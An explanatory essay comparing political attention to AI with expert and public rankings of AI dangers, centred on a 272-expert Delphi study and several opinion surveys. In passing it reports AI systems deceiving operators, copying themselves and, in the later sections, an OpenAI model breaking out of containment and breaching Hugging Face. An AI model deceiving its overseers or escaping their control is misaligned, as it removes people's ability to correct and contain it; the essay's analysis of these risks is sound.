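# Public and political fears about AI compared with the dangers experts consider most serious

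## Two opposite complaints about political attention to AI

Politicians in many countries now regularly debate artificial intelligence (AI), and critics disagree about whether they focus on the right dangers. The dangers range from faked videos and lost jobs to cyberattacks, the concentration of power in a few companies, and human extinction. Researchers have surveyed experts and the public about how serious these dangers are, and political scientists have counted what legislators discuss, so political attention can be compared with these views. Critics who think politicians have the wrong priorities make two opposite complaints.

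The first complaint is that politicians focus on small, visible harms and miss the large ones. Karl Morris, a computer scientist who unsuccessfully sought the Democratic nomination for a Philadelphia seat in Congress, made this complaint in *The World Is In Peril*, a post published on the campaign site Karl for Congress on 12 February 2026. Morris accused Congress of holding "surface-level debates about deepfakes" (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real) while ignoring "the structural risks of AI". Morris did not define structural risks, but expressed concern that AI companies put commerce ahead of safety and that they had raised their donations to candidates they considered friendly to about $100 million.

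The second complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, reported that only 3% named existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) as their greatest worry, "despite the prominence given to these risks in media and policy". O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to spend less time speculating about future risks and more on the risks that already trouble the public.

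These complaints cannot both be fully right about the same politicians at the same time, because a legislature has limited time for AI, and hours spent on deepfakes are not spent on extinction. But Morris was criticizing the US Congress of early 2026, while the London team wrote about media and policy in general and surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. Both complaints could also be partly right if politicians jump between trivial and apocalyptic risks and neglect the issues in between. One such issue is the power of a few very large companies, which both Morris and the London team object to.

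Neither complaint includes a count of what politicians said. Morris gave no figures, and O'Donovan and colleagues counted researchers' worries but assumed that existential risk was prominent.

### Experts, the public and politicians

No credential defines an AI expert, so researchers choose their own criteria when they survey experts. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server since 2020, including computer scientists, researchers in other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study the technology. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Their 272 experts had at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency,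 or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The first group mostly builds or uses AI, while the second mostly studies what could go wrong with it, so we should expect their answers to differ. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

"The public" usually means the adults of one country in one year. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the views of researchers working in 92 countries with surveys of British residents from 2023. They also describe a study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists, and a sample of the public, by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. No attitude had a majority in either group. The largest share of scientists, 41%, were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Among the public, 46% fell into a class the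 researchers labelled ambiguous, 25% were sceptical and 21% were ambivalent.

Politicians also disagree with one another. Three days before Morris's post, Representative Sam Liccardo published *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an argument against Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. Liccardo and Morris are Democrats, and Sanders usually votes with them. Yet Liccardo feared that China would write the rules, the colleagues he was answering worried about jobs and electricity bills, and Morris wanted Congress to look at structural risks. The groups also overlap a little, since the Delphi panel included policymakers from national governments, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

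### Kinds of danger

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used list of AI dangers. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

| Domain | Narrower risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group |
| Privacy and security | 2 | A chatbot repeats a stranger's medical details from its training data |
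| Misinformation | 2 | A chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | A criminal uses AI to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | A lonely teenager comes to depend on a chatbot companion |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | A firm replaces its clerks with AI and the owners keep the savings |
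| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | An AI system deceives its operators to reach a goal they never set |

Slattery and colleagues built the list partly because people use one name for different dangers. "Privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

Political catchwords fit the domains badly too. A deepfake meant to swing an election and a fake nude of a classmate both belong under misuse, but the first counts as large-scale disinformation and the second as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Morris's structural risks probably belong in the socioeconomic domain, which covers the concentration of power, inequality, the race between developers, weak governance and environmental harm. Extinction is not one of the 24 risks, because it is a level of harm that several of them might reach.

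### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

A systemic risk is ordinarily a danger that spreads through whole institutions, markets or societies. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) notes that in finance the term typically means the collapse of an entire system through linked failures. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) use the term only for risks that come from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, not for those that come directly from what AI can do.

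The European Union's AI Act gives the phrase another meaning, a legal one. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page says the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because they have actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety and security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers.

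If every bank in a country bought the same crude credit-scoring program and it wrongly turned down the same people everywhere, the harm would be systemic in the ordinary sense. It would fall outside the Act's definition, however, because the program is not an advanced general-purpose model. If a leading model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the Act would cover the harm, but it would not be systemic in the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it would come directly from the model's capabilities.

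What the legal phrase covers is also disputed. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* used the Act's definition and found 13 categories of risk in 86 academic papers, including discrimination, environmental harm, the concentration of power and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 requires companies that follow it to assess only four risks in every case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises that list for containing largely traditional AI safety concerns and almost nothing on fundamental rights. A European regulator who speaks of systemic risk may therefore mean something close to what the London authors think gets too much attention.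 Morris's "structural risks" sound similar, but Morris thinks they get too little.

"Catastrophic" means only that the harm is very large, and people choose where to draw the line. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. American law sets a higher bar in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which counts only events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. A $100 billion loss would not do that.

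The same Act limits existential risk to human extinction, though researchers often include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power over the future. Both definitions set a much higher bar than "catastrophic". Extinction would kill about eight thousand times as many people as the Delphi threshold requires, so readers can infer very little about an expert's view of extinction from a 20% estimate for a catastrophe.

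The philosopher Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to treat existential risk as a separate category. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the familiar "decisive" scenario, in which a superhuman AI causes disaster at a single moment, with an "accumulative" one, in which more ordinary harms interact and gradually weaken society until it fails. If Kasirzadeh is right, a politician who works on disinformation or inequality may also be working on existential risk, and the two complaints conflict less. Kasirzadeh grants that these slow interactions are harder to model mathematically. The accumulative path is so far a hypothesis with a worked-out scenario, and nobody has shown how likely it is.

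### Measuring concern and attention

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and researchers can ask about each. For probability, they ask for the chance of some outcome by some date. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike such questions because they present researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how unsure and divided those researchers are. The objection is fair, but questions about worries have the opposite weakness, because the answers don't show whether people think the outcome they fear has a 10% chance or a 0.01% chance.

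To measure severity, Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). This yields an average severity and a probability of catastrophe, and experts with the same average can give different probabilities. An expert who is certain of level 3 has an average of 3 and gives catastrophe no chance. Another who puts 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5 also has an average of 3 but gives catastrophe a 50% chance.

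Researchers can also ask people to name their greatest worry, or their top three, instead of asking for numbers. People can answer the single-worry question in their own words, but researchers don't learn what they would have put second.

Researchers usually measure politicians' attention to a topic by how much they speak about it. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) sorts speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 policy topics and reports each topic's share. Some topics are always debated, while others come up only when there is time. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, reports that AI made up 1.06% of substantive speech in 2023 and 1.70% in 2026. Because of this growth, a danger that fell from half of AI speech in 2023 to two-fifths in 2026 would still have risen from 0.53% to 0.68% of all substantive speech. Testing a claim that one danger has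 crowded out another therefore requires both figures.

Hearings are fewer and longer. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One dealt with election deepfakes and one with the future of journalism. Titles such as "Principles for Regulation" don't show which dangers the senators raised, so finding out requires reading the transcripts. Official reports reflect political attention even more slowly. The American Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk within a year and then once a decade. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies", but don't name AI.

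Bills and laws should be counted separately, because a single legislator can introduce a bill but passing it takes a majority. The political scientist Sarah Binder measured gridlock by listing the issues in more than 15,000 *New York Times* editorials, finding the bills on each issue, and checking whether any became law. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) repeats her method for 2013 to 2024 using an AI agent. This method can show that a danger received prominent press coverage and prompted many bills, but no law.

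The choice of measure can greatly affect the results. In an invented example, a hundred experts consider four dangers, and each names a greatest worry and a top three.

| Danger | Greatest worry | In top three | Average probability within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 40 | 75 | 99% |
| Mass job losses | 35 | 70 | 30% |
| AI takeover | 25 | 65 | 1% |
| Power-grid failure after an AI-aided attack | 0 | 90 | 10% |

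Grid failure comes first when experts name their top three worries and last when they name their greatest, because almost all of them rank it second or third. AI takeover is the least likely of the four risks but would be the most severe. If a parliament then gives fraud most of its AI speeches, its priorities match the experts' on greatest worry and probability, but not on top-three count or severity. Real surveys show similar gaps. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts picked their top three concerns, and twentieth by severity.

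## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Earlier surveys mostly asked experts how dangerous AI is as a whole, which does little to help a legislature decide whether to focus on deepfakes or bioweapons. Saeri and colleagues had their panel rate 24 dangers on one scale, in a Delphi study run in late 2025 and published in June 2026. The top five include AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the concentration of power and false information, so the ranking gives some support to critics on either side.

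### Recruitment and the three rounds

The researchers invited people from a database built from conference lists, publications and referrals, and asked them to nominate colleagues. They also recruited through an open sign-up form and professional networks. They could calculate a response rate only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The final 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities. Twelve worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis.

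Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all of them. Between rounds, the experts received one another's comments along with summaries, some of them written by AI. The researchers hoped this would resolve disagreements that came from misread definitions and leave only the real ones. On severity, experts broadly agreed that most of the risks would do substantial harm, but they still differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

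### The scale of harm

For each risk, the researchers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, according to the wording put online by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, which the researchers defined for each of ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democracy |
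|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

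The other seven cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by whichever harm reached the highest level. A wave of fraud that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count the same as an engineered pandemic that killed two million people.

The experts' one-in-five estimate includes disasters that kill no one, but news readers could easily miss this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with the one-in-five danger and harm that "could kill millions", and gave the financial threshold only further down.

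Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because experts could still reason from visible trends, while AI might change a good deal in that time. This limit puts the more speculative dangers at a disadvantage. An expert who expected AI systems to escape human control in 2035, for example, would have had no reason to give that outcome any points.

Each expert answered the severity question twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations keep doing what they do now and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

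### The five most severe risks

These five had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
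| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as by writing malware or designing a pathogen. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems having the ability to do such things, or to deceive people or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own conflicting goals. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both categories. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on competing companies and states to release AI systems before they are safe. "Power centralization" is the concentration of wealth and control among those who own or command advanced AI. "False information" covers only AI's unintended errors, since deliberate propaganda is a separate item on the list.

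Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49, about halfway between substantial and severe, but experts placed fewer of their points towards the extremes for competitive dynamics.

The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average changed. A wide interval means that a different group of similar experts might have given a rather different average, but the intervals do not measure whether the experts are right.

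The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. They put governance failure at about 14% and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people intend, at about 17%. Misalignment is the risk closest to the popular idea of rogue AI. It missed the top five for severity, even though the experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

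### What safeguards might change

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce all 24 risks, with mean severity falling by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

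Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop, from 16.6% to 7%. One panelist thought that companies could curb the race quite easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to set minimum standards and police one another. The same panelist was less sure about races between countries. Panelists were more pessimistic about power centralization. One pointed out that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Another pointed out that cheap safeguards address safety rather than market power, and that antitrust cases, which do address market power, move slowly.

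Environmental harm is the most surprising of the five risks. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a 17% chance of catastrophe from it under business as usual, so safeguards would reduce the risk by less than a third, to 12%. The 17% figure calls for some caution because the same article wrongly reports that fraud came first among the experts' top concerns. The 12% is also less reliable than the estimates for the other four risks because so few experts rated this one.

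Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. As a result, one expert may have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a licensing law. Risks that start high also have more room to fall, so a large drop between the two scenarios doesn't show that a danger is easy to reduce. The researchers did not ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

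### The experts' top three concerns

In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks, including those outside their fields, and chose up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people see so much AI-made content tailored to their beliefs that they no longer share a common set of facts.

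The experts disagreed widely. Nearly three-quarters of them left the most frequently chosen risk out of their three picks. Its support was only about twice the roughly 12.5% that each risk would have received if every expert had picked three at random.

Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not here. Overreliance, which covers people who trust AI too much or come to depend on it emotionally, rose from twentieth by severity to eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem larger to people who don't specialise in them, or that experts may care about harms the scale doesn't fully capture.

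The second explanation is quite plausible, because none of the ten kinds of harm covers lost skills, weakened judgement or loneliness. A panelist who chose overreliance described it as a slow erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and was most worried about healthcare, education and government. Someone who agreed could record that harm on the scale only if they expected it to lead to deaths or large financial losses.

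Only three risks made the top five on both questions and stayed above 10% with safeguards: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization. These three would be the safest choice for a politician who wanted a short list from this study.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. They judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as a job applicant whom a program rejects, to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They considered companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, with a typical rating of 2. The experts thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed industries.

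The experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Both typically got a rating of 4 or 5. Members of the public affected by AI got a 2 or 3.

Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panelist who co-founded the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that this mismatch was one of the study's biggest takeaways. Other industries have it too. Airline passengers, for example, are vulnerable to crashes but aren't expected to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues also compare AI with aviation, and argue that the problem is a lack of established safeguards. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing. The researchers doubt that voluntary action will be enough, because developers who spend time on safety risk losing ground to those who don't.

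Some panelists rejected the majority's view. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another gave regulators a low rating for fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Part of this dispute may have arisen because the researchers asked for a single rating that combined an actor's ability to deal with a risk, its duty to do so and its part in causing the harm. A regulator might have a clear duty to prevent fraud without having helped cause it, so experts who weighed the three factors differently would give different ratings even if they agreed on the facts.

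### How firm the ranking is

The order within the top five means very little, because the mean scores of first and fifth place differ by only 0.05. In the worked example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert puts 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which gives a mean of 2.55. Moving five of those points up one level would raise the mean by the same 0.05, to 2.60. Even the estimated chances of catastrophe overlap, since the interval for false information reaches 18.1% and the one for dangerous capabilities starts at 16.9%.

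The experts who rated each risk also differed. The 68 experts on competitive dynamics and the 120 on dangerous capabilities were partly separate groups, and each may worry more than average about its own subject. If cybersecurity specialists are more pessimistic than discrimination specialists, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the two dangers are equally severe. The top-three question avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the full list, but it required people to judge fields they may not know.

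Several panelists objected to the scale in comments that Saeri and colleagues published with the results. One calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future that was going well for almost everyone. Others put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years, and wrote that AI-aided scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. An expert who pictured a single enormous shock would have given catastrophe a much lower chance than one who used this annual threshold, and the published averages mix both readings.

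Another panelist was unsure what to compare the harm with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function work less well for certain groups of patients, who may miss out on transplants and die waiting. But if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, they might be no better off without the formula. The panelist could not tell whether to count all of those deaths or only the extra deaths compared with the alternative.

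The researchers concede much of this. They accept that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which falls between severe and catastrophic. The researchers say they needed a common scale to compare such different dangers, so they adapted the best one they could find and tested it on six experts. They say a better one would take a Delphi study of its own. Experts couldn't work out how to rate harm to AI systems themselves on a scale made for harm to people, so the researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant. There is less debate to report outside the panel. The researchers' forum summary, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, has no comments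 on its copy at LessWrong, a site where many people who work on AI risk post.

The probabilities also can't be added up to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the 18 risks rated at 10% or more would alone come to at least 180%. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they aren't independent. A single AI-designed pandemic could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure at once. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. If every catastrophe the experts had in mind were the same event, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The researchers never asked for the overall chance, so we can't tell from the study where it falls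 between these figures or whether it is above them.

Saeri and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that many risk-management frameworks, such as American guidelines for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and they say small changes to the scale could move some risks across their 10% reference level. Engineers can check an estimate for a dam against records of floods and past failures, but there is no comparable record for misalignment or power centralization, which were among the risks the experts disagreed on most.

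The ratings also reflect only what the experts thought by November 2025, when the panel finished. Eight months later, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident Axios mentioned in its report on the study. Nobody has asked the same experts whether the incident changed their minds.

### Why forecasting tournaments give far lower figures

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the chances of future events, and organisers can reward them for accuracy or for persuading others with good reasons. Saeri and colleagues report that such tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range and more than 2,000 times the bottom.

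Much of this gap probably comes from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Karger and colleagues published in 2023, counted an event only if about 800 million people died. The Delphi threshold was one million deaths, and financial losses, privacy violations or the collapse of democracy could also qualify without any deaths. The estimates of 21.5% and 0.35% would be consistent if about one in 61 of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind killed 800 million people, or one in 2,150 at the bottom of the range. Both ratios are plausible because a $100 billion loss was enough to count, so the difference in definitions could in principle explain the whole gap.

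No one has put both questions to the same people, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap between the Delphi and tournament estimates comes from the definition and how much from the forecasters. The kind of person answering probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher chances than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and they accept that their own panel may be less well calibrated. They chose specialists anyway because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. The tournament's estimate was lower even though it covered AI as a whole and each Delphi estimate covers only one risk.

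The researchers add that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a question on the site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is a loose test, because a true chance of 2.5% would also be within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. The Metaculus question also has a death threshold a thousand times lower than the panel's, but a financial threshold twice as high.

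## Where the public and experts agree and disagree

The Delphi panel had no matching panel of ordinary people, so its ranking can't show whether voters worry about the same dangers. In three other studies, researchers asked AI experts and ordinary people the same questions in 2023 and 2024.

People often confuse how worried a group is overall with which dangers it puts first. If the public rated every danger 20 points higher than experts did, it would be far more worried, but both groups would rank the dangers in the same order, and a politician could use one list of priorities for both. The results of the three studies are fairly close to that pattern, with jobs as the main exception.

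### How worried each group is

The largest of the three is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 experts living in the US. It found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from engineering to business and ethics. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population. It couldn't weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on who works in AI, so the expert percentages describe only the people who replied.

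| Pew, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
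| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worried more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The widest gap was over personal benefit from AI, which 76% of the experts expected, compared with only 24% of the public. A third of the public weren't sure. The experts' optimism is unsurprising, since they have built careers on AI.

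The experts also disagreed with each other. Among male experts, 63% thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts, though even the women were twice as likely as the public to think so. Experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to distrust companies (60% against 39%). A survey of industry experts alone would therefore have found a larger gap between experts and the public on that question.

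In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) also found that the public was more worried than experts. In October 2023 they asked 118 experts and 396 US registered voters to rate 18 dangers, from biased hiring to human extinction, on how likely each was in the next decade or two and how much harm it would do. Voters gave higher ratings on both, and the gap was wider for harm. They also favored slowing AI development more than the experts did. The researchers had emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, and the 118 experts were the roughly 1.5% who took part. Unusually worried or unworried people may have been more likely to respond.

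The third study, the German *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared 1,100 members of the public with 119 academics, most of them in Germany. The team collected the answers in early 2023, according to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026). The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in April 2026. Participants each read 15 short statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, and rated each one for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and how positive or negative they felt about it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, where a negative likelihood means that people thought the thing would not happen.

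On average, the experts rated the risk of the scenarios at 19, while the public rated it at 35. The experts also saw more benefit (15, against the public's −5). The term "expert" fits some of this group only loosely, as 62 of the 119 described their own knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed.

### Which dangers each group puts first

The public and experts shared the same top three worries from Pew Research Center's list of specific concerns: inaccurate information, impersonation and the misuse of personal data. They differed on lost jobs and lost human connection, which worried the public about as much as bias did but worried the experts much less.

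The German study allows a closer comparison because it covered so many scenarios. These are nine of them, with figures rounded.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
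| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| administers justice | −6 | −29 | 40 | 65 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |

Experts and the public both gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating. Both groups ranked the scenarios in the table's first four rows among their six riskiest. The experts' other two were AI that writes the news and AI that controls which messages people receive, while the public's were AI judges and AI that makes political decisions. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so small differences in the experts' ranking mean little. But across all 71 scenarios, the two groups' overall feelings had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

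The experts rated criminal misuse as riskier than the public did. Much of the public's higher average risk rating comes from ordinary or helpful applications, such as self-driving cars, automatic landings and medical decisions, which the experts thought were fairly safe and the public did not. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that experts are unconcerned about the worst dangers.

The public and the experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control and the end of humanity were. The experts thought both unlikely, while the public leaned towards expecting loss of control. The experts were academics who answered in early 2023, more than three years before an OpenAI model broke out of containment, and they might well answer differently now.

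The ratings in the risk column probably combine how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. The experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk of 31, less than half the 70 they gave to AI that writes news on its own. Presumably they thought extinction would be worse but didn't expect it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts and voters about the likelihood of AI dangers separately from the damage they would do. Both groups thought existential dangers were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. Voters were relatively more worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and thought existential dangers more likely than the experts did. The researchers could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

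They concluded that governments should spread their efforts across all types of danger, and that this effectively settles the dispute between people who want to deal with present harms and those who want to prevent future ones. I don't think ratings can settle that, and neither group's answers covered what it would cost to reduce each danger or whether existing law already deals with it. The results do undermine the idea that voters care only about everyday harms while experts care about distant ones, or the reverse.

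The two groups' rankings differ mainly on jobs, and the German figures help to explain why. The German experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and they rated the risk about the same. But they felt close to neutral about it overall (3), while the public felt clearly negative (−34). The experts also tended to expect that AI would create many jobs, which the public doubted. Pew asked about the total number of jobs, so an expert who expected large losses and equally large gains would not have answered "fewer". Pew's experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public about particular occupations. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

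*Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, from Elon University's research centre Imagining the Digital Future, reports whether the public and technology experts thought AI's effect on various parts of life would be more negative than positive. Privacy was the top concern for both groups, and politics and elections came third. Employment came second for the public but eighth for the experts, much as in Pew's survey. 70% of the experts expected a more negative than positive effect on wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public, so it ranked second among the experts' concerns and seventh among the public's.

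These experts were also more pessimistic than the public about five of the seven subjects that appear in both groups' top eight, including human rights and civility. So experts aren't always calmer than the public. It depends on who counts as an expert, and probably also on whether the question is about AI in general or its effect on something people value.

### How each group weighs risk against benefit

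Brauner and colleagues also worked out how much risk and benefit each contributed to people's overall feeling about AI. They fitted an equation to each group, using every participant's average ratings. On the scale from −100 to +100 the equations are:

- Experts: feeling = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: feeling = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

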